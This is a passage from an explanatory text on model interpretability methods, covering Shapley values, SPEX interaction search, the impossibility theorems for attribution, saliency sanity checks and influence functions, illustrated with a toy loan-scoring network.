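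The reply is that the network does compute 100(x₁ − x₂). If one of two identical sensors fails, that term will dominate the output, and no test on ordinary data would have revealed this beforehand. But a score of 20,000 is useful only if the reader knows it comes entirely from inputs on which x₁ and x₂ disagree.

### Sharing the credit

Removing inputs one at a time fails when either of two inputs is enough on its own. Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a payoff among the members of a team, deal with this by considering every subset of inputs. A value function v(S) gives the worth of each subset S. For a single prediction, v(S) is usually the network's average output when the inputs in S keep their real values and the rest are replaced. An input's Shapley value is the average change in v when that input is added, taken over all the orders in which the inputs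 can be added.

For Ruth, the replacements are independent draws from the four applicants' incomes and debts. Her average score is 1.81 when both values are replaced, 0.5 when only her debt is replaced, and 1 when only her income is replaced. When neither is replaced, she gets her actual score of 0.

| Order of joining | Contribution of income | Contribution of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | −1.31 | −0.50 |
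| Debt, then income | −1.00 | −0.81 |
| Average | −1.16 | −0.66 |

Apart from rounding, the two averages add up to −1.81, the gap between Ruth's score and the average score. A small change in her income or debt would leave her score at zero, but Shapley values compare her with the other applicants instead of measuring the effect of small changes.

With n inputs, many orders give an input the same predecessors, so the average over orders reduces to a sum over the subsets S that don't contain input i:

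φᵢ = Σ [1 / (n · C(n−1, |S|))] · (v(S with i) − v(S))

Here |S| is the number of inputs in S, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. Only this formula meets all four of the conditions listed in *Derivative-Based Shapley Value for Global Sensitivity Analysis and Machine Learning Explainability* (Duan and Ökten, 2023). The shares add up to the value of the full set. An input that doesn't change the value of any subset gets nothing. Two inputs that always add the same amount get the same share. An input's share under the sum of two value functions is the sum of its shares under each.

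The formula requires the value of all 2ⁿ subsets, about a million for 20 inputs and 10³⁰ for a text of 100 words, so analysts sample. They start with every input replaced, restore the real values one at a time in a random order, and record each change. One pass takes n + 1 evaluations and yields a contribution for every input, so 200 random orders of a 100-word text take 20,200 evaluations. Quadrupling the number of orders halves the typical error. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) describe several alternatives in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. One reuses every evaluated subset for all the inputs at once. Another, KernelSHAP, estimates the values by fitting a weighted regression to the sampled subsets.

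### Credit for an input the network never uses

KernelSHAP belongs to SHAP, the version of Shapley values that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced to machine learning in 2017. Duan and Ökten note that SHAP's definition uses conditional expectations, so the missing inputs are drawn given the known ones, but that the SHAP software they used assumes independent features. These two removal methods, both listed in the table above, can lead to opposite conclusions.

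The network that outputs x₁ has an average output of 0, so on an example where x₁ and its copy x₂ both equal 1, there is a credit of 1 to divide. With independent draws, knowing x₂ doesn't change the expected output, so x₁ gets all the credit. With conditional draws, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so whichever input becomes known first raises the expected output to 1 and the other adds nothing. Each gets 0.5, although the network never uses x₂. An inexact copy also gets credit. If both inputs are −1 or 1 and their correlation is 0.8, x₂ gets 0.4.

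The same thing happens in the loan example if the application form has a box for the district and the network multiplies the entry by zero. Suppose the four applicants are the whole data set, with an average score of 2. Knowing that Ruth lives in the north narrows the possibilities to Ruth and Omar, who both score 0. Knowing her income or her debt identifies her, so her expected score is again 0. The conditional Shapley values for her income, debt and district are therefore −2/3 each. Anyone who took these values to describe the network would wrongly accuse the bank of discriminating by district, much as a reader of Rudin's second model would wrongly conclude that the first used race.

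The condition about useless inputs doesn't rule this out, because it applies to the value function, and in the conditional version the district changes the value of some subsets. Shapley's uniqueness result only determines how to divide the credit once someone has chosen a value function, so the claim about the network comes from that choice.

Conditional values show what an observer could infer about the output from each input, which can be useful. An auditor, for example, may well want to know that the bank's scores are lower in the north. But because these values rest on observation, they don't show whether the network uses an input. Only an intervention on the network can show that, and this requires replacing the input independently of the others.

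Saha and colleagues consider another kind of credit for inputs that influence each other. In their example of a relay race, if the second runner gets the baton late and passes it on late, a fair account should separate the inherited delay from the delay that the runner added. To apply this to a network, they combine the network with a causal model of its inputs, and the inputs must have no hidden common causes. In the duplicate example, if x₁ causes x₂ and x₂ has no variation of its own, x₁ gets all the credit, even if the network uses only x₂. That may be a sensible account of where the variation comes from in the world, but it describes the inputs and the network together.

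### Dividing the variance

Shapley values can also divide a quantity that describes the whole function. In 2014, the statistician Art Owen proposed letting v(S) be the share of the output's variance that the inputs in S explain. An input's Shapley value is then called its Shapley effect. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) explains that when the inputs are independent, an input's Shapley effect equals its first-order Sobol index plus an equal share of each interaction it takes part in, such as half of a pairwise interaction or a third of a three-way interaction.

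Since the first-order index leaves the interactions out and the total index counts them in full, the Shapley effect must lie between the two when the inputs are independent. For the function x₁ + x₂·x₃ from the discussion of Sobol indices, the values are:

| Input | First-order index | Shapley effect | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

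The Shapley effects add up to 1, so they are easy to read as percentages. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) presents this as their advantage over the Sobol indices. They still add up to 1 when the inputs are dependent, but an input's total index can then be smaller than its first-order index. This happens for both inputs in the earlier example of x₁ + x₂ with a correlation of 0.8, where each input's Shapley effect of 0.5 lies between its two indices. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) derives inequalities between these three measures for linear models with normally distributed inputs, among other cases.

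*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) lists two drawbacks of Shapley effects. They cannot separate interaction from dependence, and they can be positive for a variable with no effect on the output. The first drawback appears in three examples where the inputs are −1 or 1 and each has a Shapley effect of 0.5: x₁ + x₂ with independent inputs, which has neither interaction nor dependence; x₁ + x₂ with a correlation of 0.8 between the inputs, which has only dependence; and x₁·x₂ with independent inputs, which has only interaction. The second drawback is the district problem again. If the function is just x₁, and x₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁, then x₂ explains 64 percent of the variance on its own and gets a Shapley effect of 0.32.

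Duan and Ökten avoid computing over all 2ⁿ subsets of inputs by dividing a different quantity, which they build from averages of products of the function's partial derivatives. Each input's share is then a sum of only n terms. Their shares and Owen's are both Shapley values and meet the same four conditions, but they can differ. For x₁ + x₂·x₃, with continuous independent inputs of mean 0 and variance 1, Duan and Ökten's method gives all three inputs equal shares, whereas Owen's gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

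### Searching for interactions in language models

Giving each input a single score hides interactions between inputs, which are common in language. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) give the example "Her acting never fails to impress" in *SPEX*. A method that scores words separately assigns positive sentiment to "never" and to "fails", although neither word is positive without the other. Scoring every combination directly is infeasible for long texts, since a 1,000-word text contains about eight trillion sets of five words.

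SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, replaces words with a placeholder and records the model's output. If each word counts as 1 when present and −1 when masked, the output is a sum with one term for every set of words, and each term is a coefficient times the product of those words' values. This is Hoeffding's decomposition again, for inputs that are present or masked with equal probability. The function x₁ + x₂·x₃ has eight possible coefficients, but only two are nonzero. Kang and colleagues rely on language models being similarly sparse, with a few large coefficients and the rest near zero. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports separate evidence for this, finding that the vast majority of interactions in the language models it tested are close to zero.

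Sparsity reduces the number of queries needed. For example, eight switches that each flip a random group of words between present and masked have 256 settings. Running the model on every setting and transforming the outputs gives 256 sums, and each coefficient falls into exactly one of them. Each sum contains a huge number of coefficients, but most are close to zero, so many sums contain only one large coefficient.

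The analyst must still find which words that coefficient belongs to. If the analyst repeats the 256 runs with one extra word flipped, the sum changes sign only if that word belongs to the set. Testing 1,000 words this way would take 1,000 repetitions. SPEX instead flips groups of words chosen by an error-correcting code, which engineers use to recover messages from noisy channels. If the interactions involve at most five words, 55 repetitions are enough for about 1,000 words. The algorithm then subtracts each coefficient it has found from the sums, which may leave another large coefficient on its own, and continues. Including the original runs, three independent sets of switches take 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 queries.

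Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness by using the recovered coefficients to predict the model's output on 10,000 new random masks per text. They report R², the share of the output's variance that the predictions account for. A perfect prediction scores 1, always predicting the average scores 0, and anything worse is negative. The table shows results on film reviews for DistilBERT, a small language model trained to judge sentiment. LIME is an older method that fits a weighted sum of the individual words.

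| Words in the review | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.67 | −0.25 |
| 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |

The perfect score in the first row means little because eleven words have only 2,048 possible masks, fewer than SPEX's budget of 16,128 queries for a text of that length. The results for long texts are more impressive. About 82 coefficients, out of more than 10³⁰⁰, account for 71 percent of the variance. On two question-answering tasks with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, SPEX scores range from 0.48 to 0.87 and LIME scores from 0.29 to 0.53.

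SHAP's very poor scores are partly an artefact of the test. Shapley values add up to the model's output for the complete text, and they were not designed to predict its output when half the words are missing. Random masks remove about half the words on average, so R² mostly measures how well an explanation predicts the model's response to texts missing many words. Fel and colleagues had trouble with this amount of deletion in their own film reviews. A high R² therefore shows that the coefficients describe the model faithfully on masked texts, but not what produced its answer to the original text.

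Kang and colleagues checked the scores more directly in one case study. They asked models about a changed version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. A Llama model answered correctly only 11.8 percent of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the final sentence, which described the physical strain of pulling the lever and should only have made the right answer easier. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8 percent. The scores had correctly identified text that was lowering accuracy, although they didn't show why it did.

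### Fewer queries, and the assumption behind them

Explaining a single answer with tens of thousands of queries is impractical for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number about tenfold in *ProxySPEX* by assuming that interactions are hierarchical as well as sparse, meaning that when three words have an important interaction, smaller sets of those words also have important effects. They trained gradient-boosted trees, a sum of many small decision trees, to predict the language model's output from the mask, and extracted the coefficients from the trees. Around 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the faithfulness of the full set. The explanations were roughly 15 to 25 percent more faithful than those of LASSO, a regression that scores words separately.

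As evidence for the hierarchy, Butler and colleagues took the largest interactions in 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images. They removed one word or image patch at a time from each interaction, and over 80 percent of the resulting smaller sets were also among the largest. However, they used DistilBERT and CLIP, which matches images with text, and both models are tiny by current standards. The hierarchy assumption fails for x₁ + x₂·x₃, where x₂ and x₃ only have an effect together. A tree that picks its splits one at a time gains nothing from splitting on x₂ first, so it can miss the pair. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that their method does poorly on functions with sparse but non-hierarchical interactions.

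Thies and colleagues also use trees in their method, ProxySHAP, which computes the trees' interactions exactly and then adds an estimate of the interactions in the trees' errors. Across 54 data sets, it had a lower error than ProxySPEX and an earlier regression method. The added estimate is noisy, however. For interactions among up to k of n inputs, they recommend including it when n is below 30 or when the number of queries is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹. For 1,000 words, nᵏ⁻¹ is a thousand for pairs and a million for triples.

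In most of these tests, "error" means the distance from the exact Shapley interactions, which Thies and colleagues could compute by brute force only for games with up to 25 inputs. For some larger games they explained decision trees, and they acknowledge that this may favour a method built on trees. A low error shows that the estimate is close to the exact interactions, but not whether masking was a sensible way to remove the inputs.

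*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) grades interpretation methods on five levels of evidence. SPEX, which Bin Yu helped develop, gets "partial" on three levels and "unaddressed" on the other two. Sanchez and Yu find its combinations of words hard to interpret. They also note that researchers have tested it on only a handful of data sets and have not shown that its results lead to improvements in a model's reasoning. The comparison of its output with sentences that people had marked as relevant is also limited evidence, because the annotators marked individual sentences and not interactions.

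They give their highest grades to iterative random forests, a method that searches for interactions in biological data. Laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five gene effects and interactions that the method suggested for a heart disease. This is strong evidence about the disease but weaker evidence about the model, because genes could interact whether or not a particular forest relied on that interaction.

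Feature importance methods show which inputs matter, and methods like SPEX also show which combinations of inputs matter. Both results depend on how the analyst removes an input. These methods give a little information about the effects of changes, because the coefficients from SPEX predict the output for any mask. But Ruth can't work out from her score of −1.16 for income that she needs 60,000 dollars, and an impossibility theorem limits what anyone can infer from SHAP scores about a model's response to changes. The scores also don't show which training data were responsible for the output or what steps the network used to compute it. Two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores, even if they compute it differently.

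## What an attribution score says about behaviour

Shapley values for a single prediction are one kind of attribution, which divides a model's output among the inputs that produced it. People often use attributions to predict how a model would respond to a change. They might conclude from a zero for Ruth's income that a raise wouldn't affect her application. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain rules for admitting patients had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The paper proves that such inferences can be no better than guesses.

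### Gradients and paths from a baseline

The simplest attribution is the gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to each input at the point in question:

gradientⱼ = ∂f/∂xⱼ at x

For Jack, the gradient is 1 for income and −2 for debt. For Ruth, it is zero for both, so it does not show that a large enough raise would get her the loan.

Integrated Gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, averages the slopes along a straight line from a baseline b to the input x:

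IGⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (b + α(x − b)) dα

The line starts at the baseline (α = 0) and ends at the actual input (α = 1). Suppose Jack is the baseline for Ruth. Along the line, income falls from 8 to 4 and debt rises from 1 to 2.5, so unit A equals 6 − 7α until it reaches zero at α = 6/7. The slopes for income and debt are 1 and −2 up to that point and zero afterwards. The attribution score is therefore −4 × 6/7 = −3.43 for income and 1.5 × (−2) × 6/7 = −2.57 for debt.

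| Baseline for Ruth | Income | Debt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −3.43 | −2.57 | −6 |
| Lena | −1.33 | −0.67 | −2 |
| Omar | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all four applicants | −1.19 | −0.81 | −2 |

Each sum equals Ruth's score of 0 minus the baseline's score. This property is called completeness. For a baseline distribution, it requires that

Σ attributionⱼ = f(x) − E[f(baseline)]

Integrated Gradients is complete if the function is reasonably well behaved, for instance if it has no jumps and has a slope at almost every point on every such line. The gradient is not complete, because Ruth's two zeros don't add up to the difference between her score and Jack's.

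Linearity is the other property that makes these methods attractive. If a model adds up separate effects, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, linearity requires each input's attribution to be the same as if that input's term were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear, which is why many users consider them more reliable than the gradient.

### The same score for opposite behaviour

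When a model has only one input, a complete attribution method must give that input a score of f(x) minus the baseline output, whatever the function does between the baseline and x. Here are four models with the input at 1 and the baseline at 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the smaller of 3x and 2 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
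| the smaller of 2x and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| the absolute value of 2x − 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The first three models have the same attribution, but a small increase in the input raises one model's output, lowers another's and leaves the third's unchanged. The last model has an attribution of zero but responds most strongly to a small change in the input. A network with one or two internal units like unit A can compute any of these models exactly.

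The gradient distinguishes all four because it depends only on what the function does right at x. How far from x it remains accurate depends on the model, and the gradient gives no information about that distance.

### The user's test

Bilodeau and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem by treating the user's inference as a hypothesis test. The user sees the attributions for an input x and has to decide between two ways in which the output might depend on feature j within a distance δ of x. Suppose the choice is between one particular rising pattern and one particular falling pattern. A test h converts the attributions into a probability of answering "falling". Its quality is measured by two numbers:

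Specificity = the smallest value of 1 − h(attributions) over all models with the rising pattern

Sensitivity = the smallest value of h(attributions) over all models with the falling pattern

Both are worst cases. A specificity of 0.9 would mean that the user recognises every model with the rising pattern at least 90 percent of the time. For any complete and linear method and any test h, the theorem states that

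specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the model and answers "falling" with probability τ has a sensitivity of τ and a specificity of 1 − τ, which is exactly on the bound. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both. A test guaranteed to catch falling models at least 90 percent of the time can have a specificity of at most 0.1.

The proof needs only one rising model and one falling model with the same attributions. Because the attributions match, the test must give both models the same probability, h, so its specificity is at most 1 − h and its sensitivity is at most h.

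Bilodeau and colleagues build such a pair by fixing the behaviour near x and attaching a straight line outside that neighbourhood. They choose the line's slope so that the average output over the baseline gives the attribution they want. For example, a model with slope −1 around x = 1 might output 1 there and 1.2 at x = 0.8. If a line connects that second point to an output of 0 at the baseline x = 0, the attribution is 1. If the line runs down to −9 instead, the attribution is 10, even though the model behaves the same near x. Linearity allows the same construction for each input separately in a model with many inputs.

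The theorem needs two assumptions. Part of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, which is nearly always true when the baseline is a black image or the training data. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to include these constructions, as the class of networks with kinked units is. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, and a user who knows that a model is linear can recover its behaviour from the attributions. The proof covers the version of SHAP that draws the missing inputs independently of the known ones. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional version but leave it to future work.

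### Worst cases and ordinary ones

One objection is that nobody trains a network to defeat an explanation method. Another is that any short summary of a complicated function must leave something out, so it isn't surprising that some pair of functions shares a summary. Bilodeau and colleagues respond that the functions in their pairs differ in exactly the respect the user is asking about, and that there are infinitely many such pairs. They also point out that ordinary statistical tests have to hold for every model that fits the hypothesis. Still, the theorem doesn't show how often training produces the troublesome models.

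They therefore add a result about averages. Take the models f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Let the baseline have mean 0, and let m, the baseline average of xⁿ, lie between 0.5 and 1. At x = 1, the attribution is a(1 − m) − 1 and the slope is na − 1. Their signs differ when a lies between 1/n and 1/(1 − m), which happens at least a quarter of the time.

For n = 2, the sign of the attribution gives the right direction for 69 to 71 percent of the models. But 69 percent of the models are falling at x = 1, so someone who always answered "falling" would do about as well without looking at the attribution. Someone who knew that the model had this form could use the attribution to solve for a and calculate the slope exactly. How much a user can learn from an attribution therefore depends on what they already know about the model, which for a deep network is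 usually very little.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on eight data sets. Five were tables, on wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone, and three were the image collections MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The average accuracy of the classifiers ranged from 80 to 100 percent. For each data set, they trained ten networks and took 20 test examples. They found the true answers by moving one feature at a time through 20 values, up to 10 percent of its range in either direction, and running the network on each. Then they checked whether the attributions could predict two things:

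- for "recourse", whether raising or lowering the feature gives the higher output on average
- for "spurious features", whether the output varies unusually strongly with the feature, more than in 80 percent of a set of comparison cases

They tried 40 thresholds for each decision and plotted the trade-off between false alarms and correct detections. SHAP and Integrated Gradients stayed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On some tabular tasks, three simpler methods did much better: the gradient, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. On images, all the methods did about as well as guessing.

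The recourse results are weaker evidence than they seem. The test treats a positive attribution as a reason to raise the feature. But for the model f(x) = x with a baseline of 0, an input of −1 has an attribution of −1, even though raising it raises the output. The sign depends on which side of the baseline the input is on, so if the baseline is the mean, the test can perform about as well as guessing, even for a linear model. Integrated Gradients generally did better when Bilodeau and colleagues used each feature's minimum as the baseline, perhaps because no input is then below it. This problem doesn't affect the theorem, which covers every possible test, including those that account for the baseline.

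The image results are limited in a different way because they concern single pixels, whereas people usually read attribution maps by region. Changing one pixel slightly also hardly affects most image classifiers.

### Running the model instead

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose stating the question precisely and running the model. Ruth wants to know what income would get her approved. The bank can enter an income of $41,000, then $42,000, and so on, and will have the answer after 20 runs.

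They also calculate how many runs are enough to detect whether a model depends on a feature at all. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the input. If it moves by at least ε somewhere in an interval of length δ, it has to differ from its starting value over a stretch of about 2ε/L. A random value from the interval then detects the change with probability of about 2ε/(Lδ), and n random values give

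sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

with a specificity of 1, since a model that doesn't depend on the feature never raises a false alarm. With L = 1, a 5 percent change in the input and a 1 percent change in the output, each run succeeds with probability 0.4. Five runs are enough for a sensitivity above 90 percent.

The number of runs needed rises steeply when several inputs have to change together. Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 for ten pixels of a watermark, which fits a success probability of 0.4¹⁰ per run, or about one in 9,500. At the same rate, 20 pixels would need about 200 million runs. These numbers are for the hardest possible models. Real networks may need far fewer runs, but nobody can be sure without knowing more about the network.

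### Networks with random weights

Well before this theorem, researchers had the more basic worry that some attribution methods might not depend on the network at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by comparing saliency maps from a trained network with maps from a null model that had the same architecture but random weights. A saliency map is an attribution for an image, drawn so that the important pixels stand out. If a map barely changes when random weights replace the trained ones, it can't help anyone debug the network.

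Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random values layer by layer, starting from the output. This changed the gradient maps but not the maps from Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each kinked unit on the way back. The Guided Backpropagation maps are sharp and look much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a network. A second test compared a normal network with one trained on shuffled labels. For the network trained on shuffled labels, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence.

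In Integrated Gradients maps, the outline of a bird stayed visible even after several blocks of layers had random weights. Each attribution is a slope multiplied by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so the outline remains visible whatever the slopes are. But the signs were scrambled, and the rank correlation between the signed maps before and after randomisation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

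In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that the choice of images had influenced the test's result. In a picture that contains only a digit, a map of the trained network should highlight the digit, and a map of an untrained network may well do the same. They therefore combined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one group and ignore the other. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the test before, passed it with these images, highlighting only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for an untrained one.

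Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the structural similarity index (SSIM), a popular measure of how alike two maps are, is close to its minimum when the maps are unrelated noise. A method that drew random dots would therefore get an excellent result on such a check. They also found that randomising the top layers leaves much of a network's behaviour intact, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. In ResNet-34, where some connections skip over layers, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the originals after one layer had been randomised.

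Binder and colleagues' own comparison ranked the methods in nearly the opposite order to the randomisation test. When they blurred the regions that each map marked as most important, Guided Backpropagation predicted the effect on the output better than the gradient or Integrated Gradients did. They still accept that an explanation must depend on the weights, but they recommend using the randomisation test only to decide whether a method passes, not to rank the methods that do.

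Researchers still run the test in 2026, but more cautiously. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of the findings by Binder and colleagues. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomising the last three layers left one method's maps almost identical on two measures (0.99 and 1.00), but SSIM was only about 0.5. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), two maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, but their top tenths of image patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The same method could therefore pass or fail depending on which measure a researcher reported.

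*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls passing the tests necessary but not sufficient. For example, Integrated Gradients' signed maps pass the randomisation test, but the impossibility theorem still applies to them.

### How the replacement changes the ranking

Researchers also grade attributions with Deletion, the test that Fel and colleagues applied to their Sobol rankings by greying out the top-ranked pixels first. Insertion instead starts from an image made entirely of replacement values and restores the top-ranked pixels first. Both tests need their own baseline to replace the missing pixels.

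In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) computed Deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, using over 2,000 images and replacing the deleted pixels with 11 baselines, including black, the average colour, added noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the baseline, so a researcher could favour a method by choosing a baseline that suits it.

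Even for linear models, the best attribution method provably depends on how the inputs are changed. For the model 3x₁ + x₂ at the point (1, 5), setting an input to zero changes the output by the input's weight times its value, which is 3 for x₁ and 5 for x₂. Adding the same amount of noise to either input moves the output three times as far for x₁. The best methods for replacement with zero multiply the weight by the value, as Integrated Gradients does with a baseline of zero. For added noise, the plain gradient is best. Both rankings of the inputs are correct, because they describe responses to different changes.

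The Insertion rankings were much more stable, but Picard and colleagues give a discouraging reason for this. About 80 percent of the Insertion score comes from images that, to the network, are very unlike the training data, because the process starts from an image with no original content. Methods do well by quickly restoring something recognisable. Most of the Deletion score comes from images that are still fairly normal.

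A good baseline should remove information without producing strange images, and none of the existing ones did both. Networks made confident predictions for most of the supposedly empty images. Filling the removed region with realistic content from a generative model can leave the evidence in the picture. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, for example, the generative model will replace the snow with more snow.

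Picard and colleagues instead searched for an image that sets all the activations just before the network's last layer to zero. This achieved a better compromise, but the image is different for every network. Using it also involves a choice about what "missing" should mean. A plain black image would be better for a user who wants to know what happens when a camera lens is covered.

### What follows from a score

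An attribution supports a true statement if the statement names the baseline. Ruth's score is 6 lower than Jack's, and Integrated Gradients assigns 3.43 of that gap to income along the straight line between them. With Omar as the baseline, it assigns nothing to income. Both statements are true, but "Income counted against Ruth" leaves out the baseline, so a reader can't tell which comparison it refers to.

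An attribution score also describes the network rather than the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises SHAP, Integrated Gradients and other methods because they assign importance to inputs that have no statistical association with the target. Suppose one sensor measures a signal plus some noise, and another measures only that noise. The second sensor's readings are unrelated to the signal, but a good network subtracts them from the first sensor's readings to remove the noise. An attribution that assigns importance to the second sensor describes this network correctly, although it would mislead someone looking for causes of the signal.

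*Signal or noise?* compared attribution maps for networks that classify heart recordings. The networks had the same task and training data, but different random starting points. All of them performed well, yet the average correlation between their maps was only 0.52. Each map may be faithful to its own network if the networks rely on different parts of the recording, but a doctor could not treat any one map as a finding about the heart.

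Attributions show which inputs matter for one prediction, relative to one baseline. The gradient also shows how the output would respond to a sufficiently small change in the input, but finding the effect of a larger change requires running the network. Neither kind of score identifies the training examples responsible for the prediction or the steps the network carries out.

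## Sensitivity to the training data and the weights

An attribution can't show Ruth which past customers led the network to double her debt. The bank could measure one customer's influence by deleting that customer from its records, training a new network and comparing it with the original, but doing this for a million customers would take a million training runs. Statisticians faced the same problem with much smaller models, and in the 1970s and 1980s they developed influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to neural networks.

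### Four numbers

The simplest possible model is a single number θ. Suppose training fits it to the examples 1, 2, 3 and 10 by minimising the average loss, and the loss on an example z is ½(θ − z)². The best θ is the mean, 4. If the last example gets an extra weight of ε, the best value becomes

θ(ε) = (4 + 10ε) / (1 + ε)

Each example starts with a weight of 1/4, so ε = −1/4 removes the 10. The formula then gives 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3.

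An influence function replaces this curve with a straight line that has the same slope at ε = 0. For any model that meets certain conditions, the slope is

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the model's weights. H is the Hessian, a table of the second derivatives of the average training loss, and describes how sharply that loss curves. An example has a large influence if its own loss is steep, or if it moves the weights in a direction where the average loss hardly curves.

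For the data point 10, the gradient is 4 − 10 = −6 and the second derivative is 1, so the slope is 6. Multiplying by −1/4 gives a change of −1.5, so the influence function predicts 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. The true answer is 2.

The prediction falls short because it uses the curvature from all four examples, although only three remain. When one of n examples is removed, the shortfall is 1/n of the true change, which is negligible for one customer in a million. When a group is removed, the shortfall as a fraction of the true change equals the fraction of the data removed. Dropping both 3 and 10 lowers the mean to 1.5, but the formula predicts 2.75. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) added a second-order term for this reason, and its estimates for groups in linear models came closer to the true effects. In the four-number example, such a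 term improves the prediction for removing the 10 from 2.5 to 2.125.

This is a best case because the error is the same proportion for every example, so the formula still ranks the examples correctly. In a nonlinear network, the curvature changes as the weights move, so the proportion can differ between examples and make the ranking wrong. The formula also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. A deep network's loss usually has many low points, and training often stops before reaching any of them.

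### Working without the full Hessian

The Hessian of a network with p weights has p² entries. For the 60 million weights Yosinski mentioned, that is 3.6 quadrillion entries. Inverting the matrix takes on the order of p³ operations.

To study one test example without writing the table out, Koh and Liang solve Hs = ∇L(test) for the vector s. Multiplying H by a vector takes about as long as computing a gradient, so an iterative solver can find s through repeated multiplications. The influence of each training example z on the test loss is then −s · ∇L(z).

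Koh and Liang checked their estimates by deleting training examples and retraining. For a logistic regression on handwritten digits, which meets the formula's conditions, the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. They also tested a convolutional network that had not finished training. Its loss did not curve upwards in every direction, so they added a constant to the diagonal of the Hessian, a fix called damping. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86 for the 100 most influential examples. But this network had only 2,616 weights, and they retrained it from its existing weights instead of starting again.

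Koh and Liang also used the method to find the cause of a known fault. They trained a logistic regression to predict whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital, after altering the training data so that it included only four children, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many other children. Its coefficients did not make the cause clear, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature marking a patient as a child. But for one misclassified child, the influence estimates of the four training children were 30 to 40 times as large as the next largest.

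### Estimates that match a different experiment

Deep networks gave much worse results. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) trained several networks on handwritten digits, deleted one random example at a time, and compared the influence estimates with three other calculations. The table gives the rank correlations for the change in test loss.

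| Network | Retrain from the start | Continue training | Proximal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 deletions, chance alone could easily produce correlations of up to about 0.4 in either direction. The first column therefore gives no evidence that the estimates predict the effect of retraining.

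The last column refers to what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. To compute it, they start from the trained network and change the weights to raise the loss on the deleted example, with penalties for changing the network's predictions on the training data and for moving the weights. The estimates match this experiment much better because it has the same restrictions as the formula. Damping keeps the weights close to their old values, the penalty on predictions removes the effect of training for longer, and starting from the trained weights avoids reaching a different low point. The errors from the straight-line approximation and the approximate solver were small by comparison.

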